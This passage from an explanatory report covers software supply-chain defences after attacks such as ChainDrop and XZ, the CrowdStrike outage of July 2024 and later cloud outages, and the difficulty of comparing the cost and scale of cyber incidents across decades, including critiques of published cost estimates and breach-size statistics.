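Signing didn't protect SolarWinds customers because the attackers changed the program before the company signed it. Newer systems also record which source code and build process produced a package. When attackers hijacked the popular package axios in March 2026, they published it by hand with a stolen token, and the missing record revealed the compromise. But ChainDrop's attackers changed keyv's source code and let the project's real release system build and publish the package, so the record was complete and accurate. As Likhith puts it, such a record can't prove that "the commit was authorized". For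 XZ, a record would have revealed that the release contained a script missing from the public code, but Jia Tan could have added the script to the public code too.

A *software bill of materials* lists the components in a product. It doesn't block an attack, but an organisation could use it after ChainDrop or XZ to check within minutes whether it had a bad version. Many organisations took weeks to do that check after Log4Shell. The list wouldn't have helped most of MOVEit's victims, because the faulty program ran on a supplier's server.

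Waiting before installing new versions takes little effort and would have stopped nearly all of ChainDrop. A user who waits three days avoids any malicious release that is found and removed within that time. The malicious code lasted 40 minutes in LiteLLM and 100 minutes in keyv. It lasted 34 days in XZ and more than eight months in SolarWinds' update, so a short delay would not have stopped either. Delaying the fixes for Kaseya or MOVEit would have made those incidents worse. Since July 2026, GitHub's automatic update service has waited three days by default but passes on security fixes at once, according to GitHub (2026).

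Security companies scan new packages without waiting for a victim, so they can discover a malicious release even if everybody else waits to install it. Likhith's company flagged ChainDrop's releases within minutes. Scanning can also fail. In September 2026 an already documented Shai-Hulud payload got past npm's own malware checks in four new releases, as Woollacott reported in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (2026), though Aikido caught it.

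Publishing controls make it harder for a worm to spread. With *staged publishing*, which npm introduced in May 2026, a new version stays unpublished until a maintainer approves it with a second login step. A worm that has stolen only a token can't give that approval. Staged publishing would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because the company's staff would have approved the update, or the XZ attack, because the attacker was a maintainer. Its main weakness is that maintainers have to switch it on. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) points out that the strongest protections are all optional and the automatic ones are moderate.

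Some programmers quoted by InfoQ want authors to sign packages with their own keys, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s. Others answer that those distributions are safer because few people can publish to them and updates arrive late. The keyv attack gives the first group some support, because the malicious changes carried the maintainer's name but not his signature. A rule that rejected unsigned changes would have blocked them unless the attackers also had his key. But such a rule would have to cover a very large number of volunteers, and npm has refused to impose one for ten years for fear of driving them away.

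The newest version of npm also blocks a package's installation scripts by default. ChainDrop started through such scripts, but by the time npm made this change, attackers had found a way to run code without them. The malicious code in node-ipc, a package hijacked in May 2026, ran when a program used the package (Snyk, 2026), as did the code in the AsyncAPI packages that Microsoft (2026) investigated in July. The change still prevents a package from running code on machines that download it but never use it.

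GitHub considers it most effective to keep long-lived credentials off build servers and issue each release a temporary one instead. ChainDrop could still have read temporary credentials from a build server's memory, but it would have had to use them within minutes. By contrast, some of the keys stolen through LiteLLM in March still gave access to their owners' accounts in August.

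## The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 and other stoppages of shared services

The SolarWinds and ChainDrop attackers exploited the access that customers give their suppliers. A supplier can do just as much damage through that access by mistake. At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to the Windows computers it protects. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but millions of machines had already received it.

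### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, runs a program called a *sensor* on each of a customer's computers to watch for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating the sensor. CrowdStrike released new versions in stages, first to its own computers and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty file was part of the other kind of update, "rapid response content", which tells the sensor what patterns of behaviour to look for and was not released in stages.

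CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February, when a new sensor version added a check for attacks that misuse *named pipes*, channels through which programs on a Windows computer exchange data. The check's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. In March and April CrowdStrike released four patterns for the check, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never looked for the missing value.

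On 19 July, one of two new patterns required a specific value in the 21st field. The sensor took whatever came after the 20th value in memory, treated it as an address and tried to read from it. The address was invalid, so the machine crashed. The sensor did not check the length of the list, and similar checks were missing from *finger* in 1988 and OpenSSL in 2014.

CrowdStrike had tested the new check with 12 automated cases and a stress test, but all of them had a wildcard in the 21st field. The program that approved each new file worked from the faulty definition, so it too expected 21 values. These separate safeguards failed together because they shared an assumption, as many of Knight and Leveson's programs did. The four successful releases had given CrowdStrike confidence but never tested the faulty part. Microsoft certifies each sensor version, but only with the content files that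 exist at the time. Loading the July file on a single Windows test machine would almost certainly have revealed the fault.

### Why people had to repair machines by hand

When an ordinary program crashes, Windows closes it and everything else keeps running. But part of Falcon runs in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which controls the memory and hardware that all other programs use. Kernel code "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application", according to Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024). Windows can't safely continue after a serious error in the kernel, so it stops the whole computer.

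Security companies accept this risk because a product running in the kernel can see the whole system and block a program before it does anything. Such a product can also start before most malicious software, and is harder for an intruder with an administrator's password to switch off.

The early start made the July fault much harder to repair. The faulty file was on each machine's disk, so the sensor read it again after a restart, and the machine usually crashed before it could download the corrected version. Some computers recovered after several restarts because the download finished in time. For the rest, the fix was to start Windows in safe mode, which loads only essential software, and delete the file, as GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* reports. That usually required someone at the machine, who also needed the recovery key if the disk was encrypted.

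CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which prevented further crashes but did not repair computers that had already crashed. At an average of 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take 2.1 million hours, or about 1,200 years of work for one person. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by the evening of 29 July, ten days after the outage.

Recovery also depended on what a company had to fix besides the crashed computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while other US airlines recovered sooner. Delta's crew-scheduling system could not keep up with the number of changes, even after the computers were working again.

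### Under 1% of Windows machines

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the outage affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Microsoft could not count them exactly because it receives crash reports only from customers who agree to send them. Despite affecting a small share of devices, the outage stopped work at airlines, banks, hospitals, stock markets and emergency services, according to CIO Dive, and cost billions of dollars.

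Such a small share of machines could have this effect because large organisations buy Falcon and households generally don't. If 1% of all Windows machines failed at random, a firm with 1,000 machines would lose about ten and could easily manage. But if the failures were all in one firm out of every hundred, that firm would lose all 1,000, including the computers its staff would have used to organise the repair. A stopped server can also hold up work on computers that don't run Falcon.

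These organisations were paying for rapid protection, and the file reached them because their machines accepted updates promptly, whereas many of WannaCry's victims had been slow to install updates.

### The case for speed and the case for stages

Attacks like Slammer and NotPetya spread within minutes, so a security company that has just learned to recognise one has good reason to send the new pattern to every customer immediately. But if every machine receives an update at the same moment, nobody can use the first failures to protect the other machines.

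In a *staged release*, the supplier sends an update to a small group of machines, waits to see whether they keep working, then moves on to larger groups. The benefit depends on how long the supplier waits between stages. The table is based on a hypothetical release in which CrowdStrike sent the July file to 1% of the machines, then to 10%, then to all of them, and still needed 78 minutes to withdraw it.

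| Wait between stages | Stages begun within 78 minutes | Machines exposed |
|---|---|---|
| No stages | Everyone at once | 8.5 million |
| 30 minutes | 1%, 10% and everyone | up to 8.5 million |
| 1 hour | 1% and 10% | 850,000 |
| 2 hours | 1% | 85,000 |

Each wait between groups therefore has to be longer than the time the supplier needs to notice a fault and stop the release. With half-hour waits, CrowdStrike would have gained very little. The early groups must also include the kinds of machine that might fail. A trial without Debian computers could not have caught the fault in CrowdStrike's Linux update of April 2024.

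Staged release leaves some customers without new protection for a few hours, and attackers may reach some of them in that time. These losses are likely to be small and scattered unless a fast worm is spreading, whereas a bad update sent to everyone hits all customers at once. Staged release would clearly have been better for CrowdStrike's July 2024 update. The company has said the file was meant to collect information about possible new attack techniques, so a delay of several hours would probably have done its customers very little harm. The choice is harder for an update that blocks a worm already in circulation, and a supplier could reasonably use shorter stages for it.

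### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike added the missing length check on 25 July 2024 and corrected the number of values. It now tests every new pattern before release and sends out rapid response content in stages, with a wait between them. Customers can also choose when and where to install this content. The length check removes this particular fault, and the staged release limits the damage from unforeseen ones.

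Microsoft requires the security companies in its partner programme to monitor the results of their updates, which "must be gradual", according to the rule quoted by SecurityWeek. Microsoft has also been working on ways for security products to do more outside the kernel. In June 2025 it announced in *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) that some partners would get a private trial version the following month.

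Before the system was ready, CIO Dive described the difficulties of running security products outside the kernel. A product there may be notified of a malicious program only after the program has started, and an intruder can interfere with the product more easily. The product may also run more slowly, which could lead customers to switch features off. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET expected products to use both approaches eventually.

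The system became generally available for Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. According to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026), it lets security products watch files and running programs from outside the kernel and block what they identify as dangerous. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to release products that use it by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike planned to follow with Falcon in the first quarter of 2027. CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu said the system would "augment" Falcon's kernel protection, which suggests that part of Falcon will stay in the kernel. A fault in that part could still stop a machine, but staged release should reduce how many stop at once.

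The change also creates a new shared component. Eight companies, including Microsoft, plan to use the same set of Windows functions for work that most of them used to do with their own kernel software. Microsoft's version may well be more reliable than theirs, and it includes ways to recover if a product fails during startup. But a serious fault in the shared functions could affect several competing products at once.

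### One supplier for much of an industry

An outage at a shared service can also stop an industry without damaging the customers' computers. Change Healthcare, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, passes claims and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers, and handles about 15 billion transactions a year. In February 2024 criminals used stolen login details to enter a remote-access system that didn't require a second proof of identity. Nine days later, on 21 February, they released ransomware, and UnitedHealth disconnected Change's systems to keep the ransomware from spreading.

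Hospitals could still treat patients, but many could not send claims or check what an insurer would cover, and pharmacies had trouble processing prescriptions. In a March survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals by the American Hospital Association, 94% reported financial harm and 74% reported a direct effect on patient care. The association was asking the government for help, so it had an interest in showing severe harm, but other evidence also suggests the harm was severe. By the end of April, UnitedHealth had provided more than $6 billion in advance payments and interest-free loans to keep doctors and hospitals operating. It also paid a $22 million ransom, but some services remained unavailable for months.

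The same thing happened to car dealers that June. Nearly 15,000 North American dealerships relied on CDK Global's software to record sales, arrange loans, order parts and book repairs. After a ransomware attack, CDK shut its systems down, began restoring them and then shut them down again because of a second attack. Dealers went back to paper, and most had their systems back by early July. The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated dealers' losses at about $1 billion. The lasting loss would be smaller if some buyers only postponed their purchases.

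As in the attack on Dyn, the hospitals and dealerships needed a second supplier rather than different software of their own. Some hospitals switched to Change's competitors during the outage. But switching can take weeks, because a hospital has to connect its billing system to the new supplier and enrol with insurers again. A competitor is therefore a poor backup unless the connection already exists.

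### Cloud services

Cloud companies run computing services for customers in many industries. When one of these services fails, the provider can often repair it once for everyone, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had to repair millions of separate machines. But most customers can only wait until the provider finishes.

Amazon's cloud service failed in northern Virginia early on 20 October 2025. Snapchat and Roblox were among the services that went down (Tomas, 2025, *AWS Outage Cripples the Internet*). Amazon traced the failure to two automated processes that updated the network addresses of a database service called DynamoDB. One ran late and replaced a newer set of addresses with an old one, which a clean-up step then deleted. Programs, including many of Amazon's own, could no longer find the database. Amazon restored the addresses in under three hours, but the services that depended on the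 database took until the afternoon to recover.

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages for millions of sites, had a failure on 18 November 2025 that closely resembled CrowdStrike's. A database change doubled the size of a file that helped its software recognise automated visitors. The file then exceeded the software's fixed limit on entries, and the software crashed. Cloudflare sent a new version of the file to its whole network every five minutes, so the fault spread around the world almost at once. On 5 December, another change made without a staged release disrupted about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for around 25 minutes. Both companies had treated configuration data as safer than program code, although faulty data can also stop a machine.

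The largest comparable outage of 2026 began at Microsoft on 12 November. Outlook, Teams and many of the company's other online services were unavailable or unreliable from 16:20 UTC until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). The cause was a defect in the servers that pass traffic to Microsoft's e-mail system. Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026) reports that an update had introduced the defect four months earlier. Under heavy load, it made servers stop responding. A Microsoft executive cited in Kelly's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) attributed the outage to "lock contention", in which many tasks wait for the same resource.

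The defect did no harm until three ordinary conditions coincided. Some servers were out of use for maintenance, Microsoft had moved Teams traffic onto the e-mail servers, and North American demand was at its daily peak. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) states that the servers would have handled all three conditions without the defect. As servers failed, the system automatically moved their traffic to other servers.

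That safeguard normally prevents outages, but it can also spread one. Suppose ten servers each run at 85% of capacity and a defect makes any server stop above 90%. If one server stops, the other nine have to run at 94%, so they all stop too. Servers without the defect would have absorbed the extra traffic, but the defect made the system tightly coupled. Staged release might not have caught the defect in the July update, since an early group could have run the update for months without meeting all three conditions.

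Within an hour of the first problems, the tracking site Downdetector had reports from 74 countries and territories (ABC News, *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage*, 2026). A judge in Manchester sent a jury home, and British police could not receive crime reports online. The number of people who lost access is unknown. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) puts it at hundreds of thousands "if not more", but Microsoft had more than 450 million paid commercial subscriptions in January, so the true figure could be hundreds of times higher.

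## Comparing the size of incidents across decades

The Microsoft outage of November 2026 is hard to compare with a worm from 1988 or 2003 because each measure of size ranks the incidents differently.

### What each measure counts

Counting machines works best for worms, which can be detected when they attack other computers. But the count gives a computer that secretly sends spam the same weight as one that has stopped working. Conficker infected millions of machines, but most of their owners could carry on working, whereas CrowdStrike's update stopped 8.5 million. A machine count also makes data thefts such as MOVEit look tiny.

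Measuring an incident by the share of connected machines it infected accounts for the growth of the internet. Code Red infected at least 60 times as many machines as the Morris worm, but a smaller share of the internet. The lowest estimate of the Morris worm's share is 2%. Code Red's infections would have been 2% of an internet of about 18 million machines, and by 2001 the internet had several times that many. The share can still mislead, because few people depended on the internet in 1988.

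Counting the organisations affected gives a better idea of the economic effect, although it gives a dental practice the same weight as the shipping company Maersk. The total also depends on what counts as a victim. In August 2025, attackers broke into one company, the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. More than 5,000 British organisations lost money as a result, according to the Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British body that rates such incidents.

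Counts of people or records suit data thefts, but they give a leaked e-mail address the same weight as a medical history. NotPetya would rank very low by such counts because it destroyed data instead of stealing it. An incident's duration depends on what one treats as its end. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file in 78 minutes, but the repairs took ten days.

Cost puts every kind of incident on one scale, but it is the hardest measure to establish. CISA's *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020) warns that security companies tend to overstate the risks their products address. Adjusting for inflation accounts for rising prices but not for economic growth. A loss of $1 billion was nearly three times as large a share of world output in 2003 as in 2024.

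### The main incidents side by side

Most of the costs in the table come from Johansmeyer's *Rewriting History* (2026), and several of them are doubtful. The Morris figure is the highest estimate from the time, adjusted for inflation, and the JLR figure covers only Britain. The last column divides each cost, in the prices of its year, by world output, which was roughly $19 trillion in 1988, $34 trillion in 2000, $44 trillion in 2004, $81 trillion in 2017 and $111 trillion in 2024.

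| Incident | Machines infected or stopped | Share of connected machines | Organisations affected | Cost in 2025 dollars | Cost per $1 million of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | 1,200 to 6,000 | 2% to 10% | unknown | at most $0.3 billion | at most $5 |
| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | over 500,000 reported | unknown | over 650 sites reported | $32.3 billion | $440 |
| Code Red, 2001 | about 359,000 | under 1% | unknown | $4.7 billion | $70 |
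| Slammer, 2003 | at least 75,000 | under 1% | unknown | $2.0 billion | $25 |
| MyDoom, 2004 | 450,000 to 500,000 | under 1% | unknown | $72.8 billion | $860 |
| WannaCry, 2017 | over 200,000 | under 1% | unknown | $5.2 billion | $50 |
| NotPetya, 2017 | unknown | unknown | hundreds | $13.0 billion | $120 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | up to about 2,500 servers | practically zero | over 2,700 | $1.0 billion | $10 |
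| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8.5 million | under 1% of Windows machines | thousands | $1.7 billion | $15 |
| JLR, 2025 | one company's | practically zero | over 5,000 | $2.5 billion | $20 |

Among the incidents with a usable count, the Morris worm affected the largest share of connected machines, even by the lowest estimate. The CrowdStrike incident stopped far more machines than any of the network worms. MOVEit affected the most people, about 90 million. MyDoom cost by far the most, and the Morris worm cost the least.

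An incident's relative size also depends on the economy used for comparison. JLR's loss was tiny relative to world output, but it was about £600 for every £1 million of British output, higher than any figure in the last column except MyDoom's.

### Johansmeyer's 24 catastrophes

Johansmeyer's paper, the first attempt at a full list of costs, covers 24 incidents since 1998 that each had many victims and cost more than $800 million in 2025 dollars. He chose $800 million instead of $1 billion because the lower threshold added two incidents to a short list. He left out large incidents with a single victim, such as the 2017 data theft from the credit bureau Equifax.

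He found 93 cost estimates in 20 sources, many of them popular articles about the worst viruses in history. If an incident had only one estimate, he used it. If the estimates were close together, he took the average or the one from the best source, and if they were far apart, he used his own judgement. He calls the result "loosely ring-fenced guesswork". For the Chernobyl virus of 1998, his only source gave a range from $250 million to "several billion". He read "several billion" as $2 billion, the smallest plural amount, and settled on an estimate of $1 billion.

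The 24 incidents cost a total of $356 billion, and 82% of that comes from 1998 to 2004. The most expensive year was 2003, at more than $130 billion. SoBig, an email worm that spread that summer, cost $73.0 billion, slightly more than MyDoom in January 2004. No incident since 2009 has reached the 24-incident average of $14.8 billion. Johansmeyer concludes that major incidents have become both rarer and less severe, and that economies can absorb them. By his figures, natural disasters cost $320 billion in 2024, almost as much as all 24 incidents together.

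The paper also sorts the incidents into four categories, but the category totals add up to $378 billion instead of $356 billion. Three of the four are about 6% too high, which matches two years of inflation at the 3% a year that Johansmeyer uses, so he probably adjusted those totals to a later year than the individual figures. This mistake is harmless, and the choice of estimates matters much more.

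### The figures from mi2g

The cost figures for SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and Swen come from estimates by mi2g, a British security firm, and those for Yaha and Mimail almost certainly do too. These six worms account for $243 billion, or 68% of the total.

*The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (Cashell, Jackson and colleagues, 2004), a report for the US Congress, described how mi2g, a firm that sold security services, estimated the cost of digital attacks. The firm collected information from banks, insurers, hackers' bulletin boards and anonymous contacts, then extrapolated to the whole world with a secret formula, so outsiders couldn't check the method. Its totals included damage to reputations and falls in share prices. By mi2g's estimates, the annual cost of attacks rose about a hundredfold between 1997 and 2003. Over the same period, estimates by a competing firm, Computer Economics, rose fourfold,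 and losses in a survey of American organisations doubled.

mi2g and Computer Economics agreed closely on Code Red, Slammer and Melissa, and mi2g's figure for Nimda was the lower one. But mi2g put the cost of SoBig at $30.9 billion and Computer Economics put it at $1.1 billion. Their figures for Klez were $14.9 billion and $0.75 billion. Cashell and colleagues suggest that the firms may have grouped related attacks differently. That can't explain the whole gap for SoBig, because Computer Economics put the cost of all viruses in 2003 at $12.5 billion, about a third of the $37 billion that Johansmeyer uses for SoBig alone. Avasant's *Impact and Threat of Virus Attacks Continues to Grow* reports that Computer Economics estimated the cost of all the viruses that appeared in August 2003, the month of SoBig's largest outbreak, at just over $2.5 billion.

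MyDoom's $38 billion is just as hard to believe. Divided among 500,000 infected computers, it comes to $76,000 each. That is about twelve times what NotPetya cost Maersk per machine, and MyDoom did much less damage to the machines it entered. Clogged mail systems would have added to the cost, but hardly enough to explain the difference. mi2g's estimates also varied. The firm published a figure of $38.5 billion in February, but *Worst cast worm damage estimates* (Donelan, 2004), a message to a network engineers' mailing list, quotes its estimate as $22.6 billion. Donelan called the firm "not necessarily well respected" and cited other research that put the damage from a worst-case worm at $52 billion to $103 billion.

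Johansmeyer knows of this criticism, but suggests that being criticised by other experts may be the best sign of mi2g's credibility, which isn't a good reason to trust a figure. In his January 2026 slides, *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?*, he concedes that the estimates for the early years are "debatable".

The next table replaces mi2g's figures with other estimates where they exist, converted to 2025 dollars in the same way. The figures for SoBig and Klez come from Computer Economics, and the range for MyDoom comes from the website Techopedia. Mi2g and Computer Economics both gave the lower figure for ILOVEYOU.

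| Incident | Johansmeyer's cost | Cost without mi2g |
|---|---|---|
| SoBig, 2003 | $73.0 billion | $2.2 billion |
| MyDoom, 2004 | $72.8 billion | $8 billion to $42 billion |
| Klez, 2001 | $39.6 billion | $1.5 billion |
| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | $32.3 billion | $19 billion to $32 billion |
| Storm Worm, 2007 | $17.5 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Conficker, 2008 | $15.9 billion | $15.9 billion |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $13.0 billion | $13.0 billion |

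ILOVEYOU probably moves into first place, though MyDoom could still be ahead of it, and SoBig falls below WannaCry. The peak in 2003 disappears. Simply dropping the six worms leaves 18 incidents that average $6.3 billion, and NotPetya goes from below average to twice the average.

The new ranking isn't reliable either. Computer Economics also kept its method private, Storm Worm's cost estimate comes from a single source, and NotPetya's known direct losses are well under $10 billion. The early mail worms may have cost more than any incident since, but these figures can't prove it. Johansmeyer's conclusion that economies can absorb such losses is less affected by these problems, since lower estimates for the early worms only strengthen it.

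### Rarer or more frequent

Johansmeyer wrote in his 2024 article for The Loop that catastrophes seemed to be getting more frequent, and in the 2026 paper that their frequency had fallen steeply. Both statements fit his list because they refer to different periods. The list has 14 incidents from 1998 to 2004 (two a year), six from 2005 to 2022 (one every three years), and four in 2023 and 2024 (two a year again).

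If incidents still occurred once every three years on average, the probability of four or more in a two-year period would be about one in 200. But all four recent incidents cost between $1 billion and $1.7 billion, not far above the threshold. Incidents of that size between 2005 and 2022 may be missing from the list because nobody published an estimate of their cost.

Johansmeyer certainly leaves out some early incidents. A speaker at a 2003 U.S. House hearing put the damage from the Blaster worm at no less than $525 million, about $1 billion in 2025 dollars. Johansmeyer lists this hearing among his sources but omits Blaster. He also omits the 2002 worm Bugbear, although even Computer Economics' low estimate would put it above the threshold. Because the missing incidents are early ones, the long-term fall in frequency is probably real, at least for incidents whose cost someone tried to estimate.

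### Rival estimates for CrowdStrike and MOVEit

Johansmeyer usually chose high estimates for the early worms but chose low ones for the two recent incidents with conflicting estimates, which makes the decline in severity look steeper.

Two firms that model cyber losses for insurers estimated the cost of the CrowdStrike outage. Parametrix put it at $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Cyence put the worldwide cost at $1 billion to $3 billion, with a best estimate of $1.7 billion. Cyence's figure is lower even though a worldwide total ought to be higher than one for 500 American companies.

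Much of the dispute is over what share of the economic loss was insured. Dividing the insured loss by that share gives the economic loss. Estimates of the insured loss ranged from $300 million to $1.5 billion. If the insured loss was $500 million, the economic loss was $5 billion at an insured share of 10%, close to Parametrix's figure, but about $1.7 billion at a share of 30%.

Johansmeyer prefers Cyence's figure because insurers told him that economic losses were not far above insured ones, but insurers know much less about the losses of companies that had no cover. He also objects that $5.4 billion would make the outage costlier than WannaCry. That is plausible, since the outage stopped more than 40 times as many machines as WannaCry infected. The true cost was probably higher than $1.7 billion, which works out to only $200 for each stopped computer, including all the cancelled flights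 and closed offices.

His case for a low MOVEit figure is much better. Published estimates of $9.9 billion to $15.8 billion came from multiplying the number of stolen records by $165, a standard cost per record from IBM. By that method, Wilton Re, a fairly small reinsurance company with 1.2 million exposed records, would have lost $198 million, nearly 80% of its annual premium income from life and health business. Nothing suggests that it lost that much. Nuance, a software company with the same number of exposed records, would also have lost $198 million, more than twice what NotPetya had cost it.

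Johansmeyer asked several insurers and reinsurers, who put the insured loss at about $700 million and the economic loss below $1 billion. He recorded the economic loss as $1 billion. Nobody else can check these conversations, but the estimates from them are more plausible than one based on $165 a record.

The recent figures also cover different kinds of loss. The $1.6 billion for Change Healthcare is what UnitedHealth expected to lose, excluding hospitals' losses. The $1 billion for CDK is an estimate of car dealers' losses and doesn't include CDK's own.

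### The Cyber Monitoring Centre's scale

Britain now has a more consistent method of comparing incidents. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent non-profit company set up by the insurance industry, began rating them in February 2025. According to The Independent, the centre considers incidents that may cost more than £100 million, affect several organisations and leave enough data to assess them properly. A committee of experts then rates each incident from one to five, on a scale like the one used for hurricanes.

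The centre bases the rating on two measures, which it states separately: the number of organisations that lost at least £1,000 in their British operations, and their total loss. According to IT Brew (2025), the loss includes interrupted business, repairs and ransoms, but not regulatory fines. Category 3 covers losses of £1 billion to £5 billion with more than 2,700 organisations affected. Category 5 requires losses of more than £5 billion and 136,000 organisations affected.

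In 2024 the centre tested the scale on three earlier incidents, described in Computer Weekly's *Cyber Monitoring Centre develops hurricane scale to count cost of cyber attacks*. It completed two live assessments in 2025, according to RUSI's *Cyber Monitoring Centre*. CIR Magazine's *CMC assesses M&S-Co-op attack as Category 2* reports the first.

| Incident | Rating | Estimated British loss |
|---|---|---|
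| MOVEit, 2023 (trial) | close to negligible | not given |
| Synnovis, a laboratory that tests blood for London hospitals, 2024 (trial) | Category 2 | £100 million to £1 billion |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 (trial) | Category 3 | not given |
| Marks & Spencer and Co-op, two retailers, 2025 | Category 2 | £270 million to £440 million |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Category 3 | £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion |

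In the trial ratings, Britain's loss from MOVEit was negligible, which fits a worldwide cost of $1 billion better than one of $15 billion. CrowdStrike's rating implies that Britain alone lost at least £1 billion, or about $1.3 billion, if the centre applied the same limits as for JLR. That would leave very little of Cyence's $1.7 billion estimate for the rest of the world.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre also publishes its main assumptions. It estimates that JLR lost £108 million for each week without production, or £540 million over five weeks. It then assumes a steady recovery over the next three months, during which JLR would lose about half its normal output and roughly another £700 million. Most of the remaining loss in the central estimate of £1.9 billion fell on suppliers and dealers. Anyone who thinks the recovery was faster can recalculate the total, which nobody could do with mi2g's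 figures.

Johansmeyer doesn't count JLR as a catastrophe because it was a single victim, but he does count Change Healthcare and CDK. In all three cases, attackers broke into one company and others lost money as well. The centre's definition of an affected organisation doesn't distinguish between them.

The scale leaves out losses abroad, so it can't rank worldwide incidents. The centre made the JLR estimate in October 2025, before production had fully recovered, and based it partly on anecdotal reports. The centre's outage data come from Parametrix, one of the two firms in the CrowdStrike dispute.

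Insurers may also come to rely on the ratings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* suggests a policy could exclude Category 5 incidents, which would be much clearer than an exclusion for war and similar to the size-based exclusion Bateman proposed. But a company's claim could then depend on whether the estimated national loss was just above or just below £5 billion, and the centre's estimate of the JLR loss had a range of £500 million.

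## Whether the largest incidents grew faster than incidents in general

The costliest events on Johansmeyer's list of 24 catastrophes came before 2005, but the list is too short and its costs too uncertain to separate a trend from chance. Databases of smaller incidents have thousands of entries, enough to measure frequency and size separately. Most entries are *data breaches*, in which an organisation loses control of personal records such as passwords, card numbers or medical files.

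### Why a new record proves little

If incident sizes follow a Pareto tail, the largest incident grows simply because there are more incidents. At α = 0.7, ten times as many incidents make the largest one about 27 times larger (10^(1/0.7)). If a second decade has nine times as many incidents as the first, the largest incident across both has a 90% chance of falling in the second.

The value of 0.7 comes from *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2010), in which Maillart and Sornette analysed 956 breaches, mainly American, between 2000 and November 2008. Above about 70,000 stolen identities, breach sizes followed a Pareto distribution with α = 0.7 ± 0.1. The number of breaches rose steeply until July 2006 and then levelled off, but the distribution of sizes hardly changed. Even at a constant rate of breaches, an α of 0.7 makes the total number of stolen identities grow as t^1.4, so doubling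 the period multiplies the total by about 2.7. Maillart and Sornette concluded that this growth alone would make people see the internet as increasingly dangerous.

*Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) looked for a trend in 2,253 American breaches between 2005 and September 2015, using a public list kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a Californian non-profit. Neither the frequency nor the size of breaches grew, whether attackers or careless staff had caused them. The same was true of breaches of at least 500,000 records.

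Because a few breaches are far larger than the rest, the number of exposed records can rise sharply from one year to the next without any underlying trend. The security company Symantec reported that this number rose by 493% from 2012 to 2013. The estimate for one breach in that total was later cut from 200 million records to 3.1 million, which reduced the increase to 282%. In simulations with no underlying trend, increases of that size still occurred in 17.6% of years.

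Edwards and his colleagues' model did less well at predicting later breaches. It gave a 16% chance of a malicious breach of 130 million records or more in the three years from September 2015. In that time, the public learned that a 2013 attack on Yahoo had exposed nearly 3 billion accounts. The model's published parameters put the chance of a malicious breach that large at about 0.3%. This suggests that the tail was heavier than the model allowed, though one extreme case chosen afterwards can't refute a model. The plotted data also depart from the fitted curve above a million records.

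### Hacks above a million records

Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, returned to the question with data up to September 2017. They combined the Clearinghouse's list with another public database and kept the 1,713 American breaches of more than 10,000 records. The number of breaches above 50,000 records showed no trend. But among hacks alone, meaning thefts by outsiders through software, they found growth, which was faster for larger thefts.

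| Hacks of more than | Number, January 2005 to September 2017 | Growth in frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 records | 623 | 8% |
| 100,000 records | 242 | 11% |
| 1 million records | 88 | 19% |
| 10 million records | 41 | 17% |

If growth had been equal at the 10,000 and 1 million thresholds, a gap this large in that direction would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The total above 50,000 records stayed level while hacks increased, so other kinds of breach, such as lost laptops, must have declined.

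The tail index for hacks fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015. Under the Pareto formula, the chance that a hack of more than 10,000 records exceeds 100 million is 10,000^−α, which is about 1 in 400 at α = 0.65 and 1 in 25 at α = 0.35. The largest hacks are rarer than this formula implies, but with the maximum of 10 billion records that Wheatley and colleagues used in their forecasts, the chance at α = 0.35 is still about 1 in 31.

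The growth rates in the table and the fall in α imply similar increases in the share of hacks above 10,000 records that exceeded a million. The growth rates give a rise from about 6% to around 20%, and the Pareto formula gives a rise from 5% to 20%. Both calculations use the same breaches, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation, but it shows that the result doesn't depend on the choice of method.

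Edwards and colleagues may have seen no such trend in largely the same data because they grouped hackers with dishonest employees and card fraud, which could hide a change in hacking alone. They also had only 93 malicious breaches above 500,000 records. Timing mattered too, because their data ended in September 2015 and 47 of the 88 hacks above a million records took place after the start of 2014. They acknowledged that large breaches might have become more common too recently for their model to detect.

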